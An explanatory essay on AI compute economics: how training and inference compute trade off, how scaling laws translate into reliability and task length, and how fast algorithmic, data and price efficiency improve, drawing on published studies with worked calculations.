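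When a model will be heavily used, training a smaller one for longer can reduce total compute. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana et al., 2024) gives the example of a developer planning a 13-billion-parameter model that is expected to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text can match its quality with 17% less total compute, a saving of 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. The smaller model uses 2.4 × 10²² FLOP less for inference, so its additional training must use about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP.

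Google went much further with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which it trained on 8 trillion tokens, or about 890 per parameter. Growing demand for tokens strengthens the case for this approach. Emberson and Sevilla (2026) found in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* that this demand appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to meet it.

Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, object that a developer can't know a model's lifetime use in advance. They tried to make inference more efficient by changing the shape of the network while keeping the parameter count and training text fixed. Their 3-billion-parameter design generated up to 42% more tokens per second than Meta's Llama 3.2 model of the same size, with slightly better accuracy. A developer can therefore make inference more efficient without using more training compute, at least until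 the best design is in use.

### When to spend similar sums on both

Erdil uses the exchange rate between training and inference compute to argue that AI companies should spend similar amounts on each. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and that multiplying its training compute by ten would let it divide its inference compute by ten without changing the quality that users see. Making that trade would reduce its total compute from 101 units to 20.

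The same reasoning works for other rates. Let T and I now be total compute for training and inference, and suppose that 1% more training compute allows r% less inference compute at equal quality. The extra training costs 0.01 × T and saves 0.01 × r × I. The company should keep shifting compute into training until the cost equals the saving, at

T = r × I.

Training's share of the total is then r / (1 + r). The exponent r is also the number of tenfolds of inference compute that replace one tenfold of training compute, so earlier estimates can be used directly:

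| Source of the rate | Inference factor per tenfold of training | r | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla, corrected and converted to compute | 4.5 | 0.66 | 40% |
| Jones | 15 | 1.18 | 54% |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, upper end of the rule of thumb | 100 | 2 | 67% |

Uncertainty about the exchange rate therefore has little effect on the best split between training and inference compute. The best split would give one kind ten times as much compute as the other only if r were above 10 or below 0.1, and no estimate is near either value.

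The argument requires the rate to hold only near the company's current position, but it fails on the arms of the L. A company that has already made its model as small as it can may still use most of its compute for inference, because more training no longer reduces the inference compute it needs. Erdil also notes that developers can't predict demand perfectly and that compute used later is likely to be cheaper than compute used now. Because r also varies between tasks, a general-purpose model has no single best split for all its users.

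### Laws that cover both kinds of compute

Several researchers have tried to put training and inference into one formula. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add a term for the number of attempts, k, to Chinchilla's law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ.

Here L is the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and γ describes the returns to more attempts.

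Under this formula, the exchange rate between training and inference compute changes as training compute is cut, and inference compute can replace only a limited amount of it. Suppose the training terms add up to 0.30, the attempts term is also 0.30, and γ is 0.3. Suppose also that a tenfold increase in training compute reduces the training terms by 30%. A tenfold cut then raises them from 0.30 to 0.43. To keep the total the same, the attempts term must fall to 0.17, which takes about 6.5 times as many attempts. A second tenfold cut would raise the training terms by another 0.18, but the attempts term can fall by at most 0.17, so no number of attempts can make up the difference.

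Roberts and colleagues fitted this law, and a second one that predicts the success rate directly, to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Each model had the same inference budget, 2 × N × k, so smaller models could make more attempts. Under both laws, the optimal model is much smaller and is trained on much more text than under Chinchilla's rule.

The team trained 21 such models to check the prediction. With equal training budgets and equal inference budgets, the best of them beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model succeeded 49.9% of the time with about 27 attempts, while a 455-million-parameter model succeeded 27.3% of the time with about two. The advantage persisted after further training on the three tasks where the team tested this, though the recommended models became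 somewhat less extreme.

These results measure coverage, and *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that they support the recommendation only for that measure. Success rates were also very low on some tasks, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of easy science questions. Roberts and colleagues also extend their forecasts to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the compute of their largest run.

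In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) studied how an imperfect judge affects the choice among attempts, using linear regression, a model simple enough to solve mathematically. With a perfect judge that always picks the best attempt, the error falls with the inverse square of the number of attempts, and for some combinations of data and attempts, additional inference helps more than additional training data. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. With a sufficiently bad judge, there is an optimal number of attempts, and making more increases the error. They also found a similar optimum when small language models answered school mathematics problems and another model scored the answers.

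## Does the answer depend on how output quality is measured?

The same improvement in a model can look like diminishing, steady or growing returns to compute, depending on the measure. Accuracy on a single step rises more and more slowly as it nears 100%, while the number of steps the model can finish without a mistake keeps growing. Which measure matters depends on what the work is for, so a flattening benchmark curve is weak evidence that extra compute is no longer worthwhile.

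### One improvement on four scales

For an answer of T tokens and training compute C, the model that Fogelson and colleagues use to link loss to success becomes

accuracy = exp(−A × C^(−α) × T).

The reducible loss, A × C^(−α), falls by about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute if α is 0.154, the value based on Chinchilla's published figures. The same reasoning applies to larger units, such as the steps of a long task. The table starts from an error rate of 1% per step and reduces it by 30% for each tenfold increase in compute.

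| Compute | Success on one step | Success on 300 steps in a row | Nines of reliability | Steps finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 99.00% | 4.9% | 2.00 | 69 |
| 10× | 99.30% | 12.2% | 2.15 | 99 |
| 100× | 99.51% | 22.9% | 2.31 | 141 |
| 1,000× | 99.66% | 35.7% | 2.46 | 202 |
| 10,000× | 99.76% | 48.6% | 2.62 | 288 |

Success on one step shows diminishing returns. The first tenfold increase adds 0.30 points and the fourth adds 0.10. The last column shows growing returns, with gains rising from 30 steps to 87.

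Nines of reliability count the nines in the success rate, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is the negative base-10 logarithm of the error rate. Because the error rate falls as a power of compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of nines, about 0.15 here. Even with these steady returns, one more nine takes about 3 million times the compute.

Success on the 300-step task follows the S-shaped curve typical of test scores. The curve is steepest at a success rate of about 37%, where a tenfold increase in compute adds about 13 percentage points. A longer task shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape, so with this exponent the success rate on any task can't rise much faster than that.

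*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula of this kind to 12 benchmarks, using 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. When fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute to within 2 points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. This supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation behind it, since a more flexible formula did almost as well. The exponent also differed between benchmarks.

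### How long a task can get

Suppose each step fails with probability ε, the steps are independent and one error ruins the task. The chance of finishing n steps is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε.

Halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps a model can complete, whatever the required success rate. At a required success rate of 50%, a 1% error rate allows about 69 steps and a 0.5% error rate allows about 138. At 90%, these fall to about 10 and 21 steps.

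But if errors fall only as fast as Chinchilla's reducible loss, halving them takes about 90 times the pretraining compute. Task length then grows as compute to the power 0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute adds more task length than the one before, but task length still grows far less than proportionally to compute.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the formula to argue that tests made of short tasks hide much of the benefit of scaling. They also tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

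Almost all the models Sinha and colleagues tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, were nearly perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains from size did not seem to shrink. The researchers did not fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes.

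They then asked leading models of 2025 to add up a long list in a single turn, and found the longest list each could handle with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step had the same chance of error, the accuracy per step would be about 99.99% for GPT-5, 99.95% for Claude and 99.81% for Gemini. The models would therefore score almost the same on a one-step test, even though GPT-5's longest list was about 18 times as long as Gemini's.

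Adding numbers is an artificial task that a short program could do perfectly. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

The length of the METR software tasks that models can complete has grown much faster than the Chinchilla exponent implies. The 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows about 4.1-fold a year and that better algorithms contribute another 2.8-fold. At these rates, the horizon doubles with roughly every fourfold increase in effective compute, compared with every 90-fold increase in the derivation from the Chinchilla exponent. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools probably account for much of the difference, since the derivation covers only pretraining.

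Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, and conclude that the growth of the time horizon must be proportional to the growth of compute. If compute grows only as OpenAI has projected, they expect agents to reach one-month horizons at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend continued. The historical data only weakly support the proportional relation, because any two quantities that grow at constant rates will fit such a relation whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues describe their experimental evidence as limited.

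### When steps are neither independent nor equally hard

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the 69-step figure as only a baseline. An agent can go further if it notices and repairs its mistakes or if its errors cluster. For example, an agent might average one error per 100-step run. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs succeed, but 90% succeed if one run in ten contains ten errors and the others contain none.

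Errors can also cluster because one error makes later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's earlier answers with invented ones, some of them wrong. The more of these answers were wrong, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were right, but still got worse when some were wrong. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

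For real tasks, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. He later withdrew this proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, to METR's data. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

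This makes a large difference to users who need high reliability. An agent with a constant failure rate succeeds 99% of the time on tasks 1/69 as long as its 50% horizon, but if k is 0.6, the tasks have to be about 1/1,160 as long as the horizon. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so Ord considers horizons at that level deeply uncertain.

The apparent fall in the failure rate may also come from mixing tasks of unequal difficulty. If agents fail at 2% a minute on half the tasks and 0.2% a minute on the other half, the average starts at 1.1%. By 100 minutes, most attempts at the harder tasks have failed, and the average for the attempts still running is about 0.46%, although the rate on each task has not changed.

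*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a time-horizon curve like METR's cannot rule out a rising failure rate within tasks. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how often an agent succeeds at it twice. Repeated runs in the older of METR's two public data releases pointed to a rising rate for all five frontier models, but in the newer release this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Both results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that tasks of every length have the same spread of difficulty.

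How much a better model gains depends on whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. If an improvement halves the failure rate at every point, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1/k). That is 3.2 for k = 0.6, 2 for a constant rate and 1.4 for k = 2, which is close to Zhao's median estimate for frontier models in the newer data. The same improvement in reliability per step can therefore increase task length by different amounts, and measuring the increase would require experiments with the same task at several lengths.

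### Can a fixed budget catch up?

The choice of measure also determines whether a developer with little money can match a rich one. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. Both developers gain 1.4-fold a year from cheaper hardware and 2.8-fold a year from better algorithms.

Under Chinchilla's formula, the gap in loss between the two developers widens for a little over three years and then shrinks. By that time the leader has removed so much of its reducible loss that further spending lowers it only slightly, while the other developer still has plenty left to remove.

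Fogelson and colleagues, including the three researchers who wrote that paper, worked out which other measures behave this way. They call a measure "meek" if the gap eventually closes and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with an upper limit is meek. A smoothly rising measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (log log C).

A measure that follows log log C grows extremely slowly. It gains the same amount each time compute is squared, so going from 10¹² to 10²⁴ FLOP adds only as much as going from 10⁶ to 10¹². The leader's advantage stays constant on such a measure, but it keeps growing on one that grows as fast as log C, such as nines of reliability.

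The poorer developer never closes its lag in years, whichever measure of quality is used. At Fogelson and colleagues' growth rates, it moves along the leader's path at 55% of the leader's speed, so it is 4.5 years behind after 10 years and 9 years behind after 20. The gap in quality closes only if the leader's progress over the years of lag makes almost no difference to the measure.

Suppose that in chess each player has a strength, and a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, ignoring draws. If the world champion has a strength of 1, a cheap program 100 and an expensive one 10,000, the programs beat the champion 99% and 99.99% of the time. If the programs' strengths rise to 10,000 and 100 million, both win practically every game against the champion, but the expensive program's win rate against the cheap one rises from 99% to 99.99%. The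 gap between the programs therefore nearly disappears when measured by win rate against people, but widens when measured by playing strength, as long as strength can keep growing. Elo ratings are the logarithm of this strength, so if a rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength grows as a power of compute.

Fogelson and colleagues apply the same idea to METR's time horizon. The next table uses their constants. It assumes that the models were equal at GPT-4's release in March 2023 and that the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months.

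| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's 50% horizon | Fixed-budget developer's 50% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% and 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 68 hours | 99.97% and 97% |

Between the two rows, the gap on one-hour tasks falls from about 26 points to 3, while the ratio between the horizons rises from 14 to 210. Fogelson and colleagues describe their version of this calculation as stylised and not a forecast.

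The results concern the long run and depend on hardware and algorithms continuing to improve for everyone. A leader that keeps its best methods secret would slow the convergence. The evidence so far is inconclusive. *Meek Models* found that the best models in a fixed price band were converging with the best overall, but when it compared models by parameter count, the gap seemed constant or growing.

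### What a benchmark point is worth

Benchmark points are rarely all worth the same, so sceptics can't conclude that the gains in use are small just because each tenfold increase in compute adds only a few points.

Suppose a correct piece of work is worth $100 and a wrong one costs $1,000 to put right. The expected value of using a model with success rate p is then 1,100 × p − 1,000 dollars. Below a success rate of about 91%, using the model loses money on average, so raising the rate from 50% to 90% brings no benefit because the user is still better off without the model. Raising it from 91% to 99% increases the expected value from $1 to $89. If the user can spot and discard wrong work for free, the value is proportional to the success rate.

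The reply therefore refutes the sceptic's inference but doesn't show that returns in use are high. In the same example, going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only about $1, even though it is an extra nine and would take about 3 million times the compute on Chinchilla's exponent.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that task length may track economic value better than accuracy on short tasks does, since employers often pay people for their time. This holds best for work that can't be divided. If a person can split a 64-hour project into pieces, an agent that handles one hour at a time needs 64 assignments. Doubling the length it can handle saves 32 assignments, the next doubling saves 16, and the one after that saves 8. For such projects, even exponential growth in task length brings diminishing returns.

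Fogelson and colleagues describe two programmers with the same coding agent. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct within that interval, where success can't exceed 100%. The other cares about how long a task the agent can complete with a tolerable error rate. As models improve, the first programmer will care less about having the most expensive one, while the second will keep noticing the difference between it and cheaper models.

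Some uses depend on whether a model passes a quality threshold. Once a model can reliably help someone reproduce a software vulnerability, it may already enable much of the possible harm, and further improvement may add little. In winner-takes-all competition, however, a tiny advantage can win the whole prize, as when a contract goes to the highest-scoring model whether it leads by 0.1 points or 10.

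Revenue can rise even if quality stays the same, because a company can serve more customers or do more work for each of them. Using revenue would still seem to avoid the choice of scale, and Fogelson and colleagues call for more research on how it grows with compute. METR's expenditure horizon comes closer to measuring the value of quality, but it depends on an estimate of what the same improvement would cost if people did the work.

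## What does an efficiency gain do to the compute that a given quality needs?

An efficiency gain reduces the compute needed to reach a given quality, but the size of the reduction can depend on the developer's compute budget and on the quality level. Published estimates of how fast training compute requirements fall range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year. Much of that spread exists because researchers measure different things.

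Efficiency gains affect the curve of quality against compute in different ways. A faster chip makes each operation cheaper but doesn't change the curve. Other improvements move the curve to the left by a fixed factor, make it steeper, or raise the level at which it flattens out.

### Cheaper operations, same output

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. A standard program calculates the whole table of comparisons, writes it to the chip's large but slow memory, and reads it back for the next step, so the chip spends much of that time waiting for data. FlashAttention, a program from 2022, works through the table in blocks that fit into the chip's small, fast memory and combines the results as it goes. Its output is the same as the standard program's, apart from rounding.

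Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put FlashAttention's speed-up over standard attention at two to four times, but the gain in their own training runs was smaller. Training time fell from 106 to 83 minutes for a small model, and from 484 to 320 minutes for one about twice the size. The number of operations needed for a given loss barely changed, so the curve hardly moves on a chart of loss against FLOP but shifts left on a chart of loss against chip-hours or dollars.

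Exact speculative decoding does something similar for inference. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, accepting or rejecting them by a rule that leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. This takes somewhat more arithmetic but less time. In both cases, output quality rises only if the developer uses the freed chips for more training or longer inference.

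### A constant factor, and how to measure it

Layer normalisation reduces the number of operations needed for training. The numbers passing through a network can grow or shrink from layer to layer, which slows training. Layer normalisation takes the numbers that a layer produces for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their spread, so the next layer receives numbers of similar size. In an early test, a network with this change needed about 60% of the usual training steps. Its compute multiplier was therefore 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

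Sanderson and colleagues measured such multipliers on two scaled-down versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 model. They trained the basic version of each for 50,000 steps, then trained a version with one change and recorded the step at which it first reached the basic version's final loss. With rotary embeddings, a way of encoding how far apart two tokens are, the smaller model reached that loss after about 26,700 steps, which gives a multiplier of 1.87. If a changed version never reached the basic version's loss, they instead counted the steps the basic version needed to reach the changed version's best loss.

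| Change | Multiplier at about 50 million parameters | At about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two changes reduce the memory or the number of comparisons that attention needs. Sanderson and colleagues call these two compute-dependent, because they harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one. They call the first three changes compute-independent.

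The results support this division only weakly. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. With sparse attention, it reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the basic version, within the same number of steps. The multiplier must then be at least 1 by the paper's definition, but the paper gives 0.96. The figures for multi-query attention have the same problem.

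### Gains that grow with scale

The transformer replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can look back at every earlier token directly, and in training it processes all the tokens of a text at once. The overhead of this design brings little benefit in a tiny model but more in larger ones.

A short calculation shows how the multiplier then behaves. Suppose the reducible loss is a × C^(−p) with the old method and b × C^(−q) with the new one. If the multiplier is f, the new method needs only C / f to match the old method's loss at C. Setting the two losses equal gives

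f = (a / b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q).

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the multiplier f is constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, f grows with compute. With p = 0.07 and q = 0.10, for example, f is proportional to C^0.3, so each tenfold increase in compute doubles the multiplier. A multiplier of 10 in a small experiment would become 640 after six such increases.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this pattern in LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. They also compared a modern transformer with a version without four later improvements, and the slopes were nearly identical.

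These ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, also show why researchers can't multiply published gains to find the combined gain. Multiplying the separate gains between the LSTM and the modern transformer gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes together achieved a factor of 7.9.

At this small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of only about 76 times since 2012, even after including other studies' estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, implies a gain of about 22,000 times. If the slopes hold up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a typical large budget for 2023, their total rises to about 3,360 times, which closes most of the gap in proportional terms. The transformer then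 contributes a factor of 352. The switch from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and text contributes a factor of 3.7, because the two rules recommend similar models at small budgets and diverge at large ones. All the constant gains together contribute a factor of only 2.6.

This extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, as Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A revision of the paper halved the total from 6,930, the figure that Tadepalli (2026) quotes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Gundlach and colleagues report that the transformer and the Chinchilla rule still account for most of the gain when they vary the difference between the slopes by 25%. They also admit that nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers, which could make the gap look too large.

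Unlike the experiments, the statistical evidence suggests that the slope has barely changed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested versions of its formula in which the scaling exponents could improve over time, and found that such improvements contributed almost nothing. But its data come from models that differ in many ways, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The experiments isolate the change in slope, but they used only tiny models.

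A broader objection is that both sets of experiments leave out much of what developers have done recently. Josephson's essay on the study with Sanderson, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), lists inference techniques, reinforcement learning and changes in data among the omissions. Neither team trained a mixture-of-experts model, and Gundlach's account stops in 2023. Epoch AI adds that models have lately improved without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on scale can't easily explain this improvement, but better data might.

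The measured rate of progress also depends on the design used as the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts design worth a constant factor of 2 and trains it with more compute each year. Its multiplier over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year in Gundlach's extrapolation, while its multiplier over an ordinary transformer stays at 2. Both figures are correct, but the 63% growth comes entirely from using more compute with an existing design, and it would stop if budgets stopped growing. The constant gains in Gundlach's reconstruction add up to only about 9% a year, so faster progress at a fixed budget would have to come from new inventions or from sources that the experiments left out.

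### A higher ceiling

A compute multiplier can't describe an improvement that makes a previously unreachable quality possible. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Khatri and colleagues, greater numerical precision raised the highest achievable pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61, so no amount of compute would have brought the old method to 0.55.

Hernandez and Brown faced a milder version of this problem in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. They point out that the same comparison with older methods can give an extremely large number that means little when a capability has only just become possible.

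Better data can raise the maximum quality a language model can reach. Suppose again that a developer has 20 trillion useful tokens. Under Besiroglu's refit of Chinchilla's formula, the loss can't fall below about 1.846, however large the model. If better filtering or new sources double the supply of equally useful text, the limit drops to about 1.839. That drop is small in absolute terms, but it removes more than a fifth of the reducible loss that remains at the old limit. While the formula holds, no gain in chips or algorithms would lower this limit.

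The main experiment on data measured a multiplier rather than a ceiling. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, newer data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and newer recipes gave a multiplier of 3.7.

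If the two gains were fully independent, they would multiply to a factor of 44. Patel and Han report a combined gain of 1.57 times per year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but gains that add in test-score points don't necessarily multiply in compute.

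Their compute budgets were also just small enough to avoid running out of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection had about 9 billion. A run with ten times the compute would need about 18 billion tokens and would have to repeat text from the 2019 collection, so the advantage of the larger modern collections could grow.

Patel and Han also see a reason why the advantage could shrink as models grow. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully selected text, while large models can learn something useful even from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to read it many times. The same filter could therefore reduce the compute that small models need for a given quality but lower the best quality that large models can reach.

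### How fast do training requirements fall?

Most yearly estimates come from comparing existing models. The simplest method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it at different dates, and see how fast their training compute fell. This can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. Epoch AI mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate lasted a year, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

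The alternative is to fit one formula to many models, with compute and release date as inputs. This uses more of the data but usually assumes that every company has equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, relaxing such assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

The table compares the two kinds with the experimental estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress on a scale that combines many tests. For his 2025 estimate, Aaron Scher tracked individual levels of capability over time. The figures in the first three rows come from Epoch AI's essay.

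| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining performance, 2012–2023 | 3× (95% interval 1.5× to 64×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Level on the combined scale | 6× (2× to 50× across model families) |
| Scher | A level that earlier models had reached | Median 16×, best guess 20× (80% interval 2× to 200×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to large budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
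| Patel and Han | Score on easy tests, small budgets, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |

Over six years, an annual rate of 1.6x compounds to about 17x, a rate of 3x compounds to 729x, and a rate of 20x compounds to 64 million x.

Estimates based on test scores tend to be higher partly because they include some gains made after pretraining. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so the estimates mostly count pretraining compute, and gains from reinforcement learning look like more efficient pretraining. Developers may also train for the tests themselves, which raises scores more than it improves ordinary work.

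Scher's figure is for catching up to a level that another developer has already reached. A developer who is catching up can copy published methods and train on the outputs of better models. The figure is weak evidence of how much further the leading developer can get with the same compute.

Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He questions this estimate because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, is about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain much of that gain, but he isn't convinced that they explain all of it. Comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute but scored far higher on MMLU, implies a lower rate of 2× to 5× a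 year.

### Cheaper answers and more expensive records

A change can make a model much faster to run without making it faster to train. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds but left training time almost unchanged and made predictions slightly worse. Progress in inference therefore has to be estimated separately, and most estimates use prices because companies publish them.

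*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of reaching a fixed test score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost is the number of tokens a model used on the whole test multiplied by the lowest price on offer. The main analysis covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Test | Yearly fall in price, all developers | Open models only | Open models, after removing cheaper hardware |
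|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× | – | – |

Anyone with the hardware can offer an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the last column, about 3× a year, as the contribution of better algorithms. That estimate depends heavily on which models they include. When they include all open models instead of only the best-value ones, the adjusted figure is 1.9× for mathematics and 0.85× for science. The science figure is below 1 because the price at a given score fell by about 1.2× a year, more slowly than the price of hardware. For software, the data are consistent with no fall in price.

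An earlier study by Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. It compared prices per token, which doesn't account for newer models writing far more tokens per answer. It also used fewer models than *The Price of Progress* and started earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast. Both studies found that prices fell faster at higher scores. In *The Price of Progress*, the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond was about 31-fold for the best group of models and 1.7-fold for the weakest.

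Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by 3× to 18× a year. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but a new record takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed cut the rate of improvement among the best-value models by about half. Doing so made no difference for the record-setting models, but because there are only seven of them and their costs rise with date, the regression can hardly separate the effect of cost from that of date.

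### The compute behind small models

Falling prices also reflect extra spending on training. Tadepalli points out that a developer can cut inference compute by training a small model for longer or by distilling a large one, but the extra training cost offsets part of the saving on each answer.

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, which gives the student more information than the single token that comes next in a text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If only the student's own training compute is counted, the student looks more than 30 times as efficient as its teacher.

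The efficiency gain shrinks or disappears when the teacher's training is counted. If training the teacher took 100 units of compute and training the student took 3, the pair took 103, slightly more than the teacher alone. If ten students share the teacher, each accounts for 10 units of the teacher's training and 3 of its own, so the gain is about 8-fold instead of 33-fold. A developer who needed the teacher anyway may reasonably leave out its compute, but an outsider without access to such a teacher can't repeat the student's result with 3 units.

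The teacher also uses compute to produce the training material. Training takes about three times as much compute per token and parameter as generating, so a teacher ten times as large as the student uses more than three times as much compute to write the text as the student uses in one pass of training on it. Published training figures usually cover only the student's run.

Distillation reduces the compute needed for a given quality only below the teacher model's level. If the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation can produce similar quality with a much smaller budget, but it doesn't show how to get a better model from 10²⁵ FLOP.

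## What would an efficiency gain under a fixed compute budget reveal?

If a developer makes its software more efficient and uses all the compute it saves on the same tasks, the change in output quality shows whether compute was limiting quality. If it was, quality should rise by roughly as much as the scaling curve predicts. A smaller rise is harder to interpret, because something other than compute may limit quality or the saved compute may have gone to other work.

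The test design, predictions, worked examples and sample sizes below are original reasoning based on published slopes, not results from a published experiment. The evidence on prices and research laboratories comes from the studies named.

### The test

Suppose an agent has enough compute for 1 million tokens per task, and its success rate rises by s percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. An engineer then finds a way to process m times as many tokens on the same chips in the same time. The agent now gets m million tokens per task, and nothing else changes. The predicted change in its success rate is

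s × log₁₀(m).

On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues measured an average gain of 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens. At that rate, doubling efficiency should add 3.5 points and a tenfold improvement should add 11.7.

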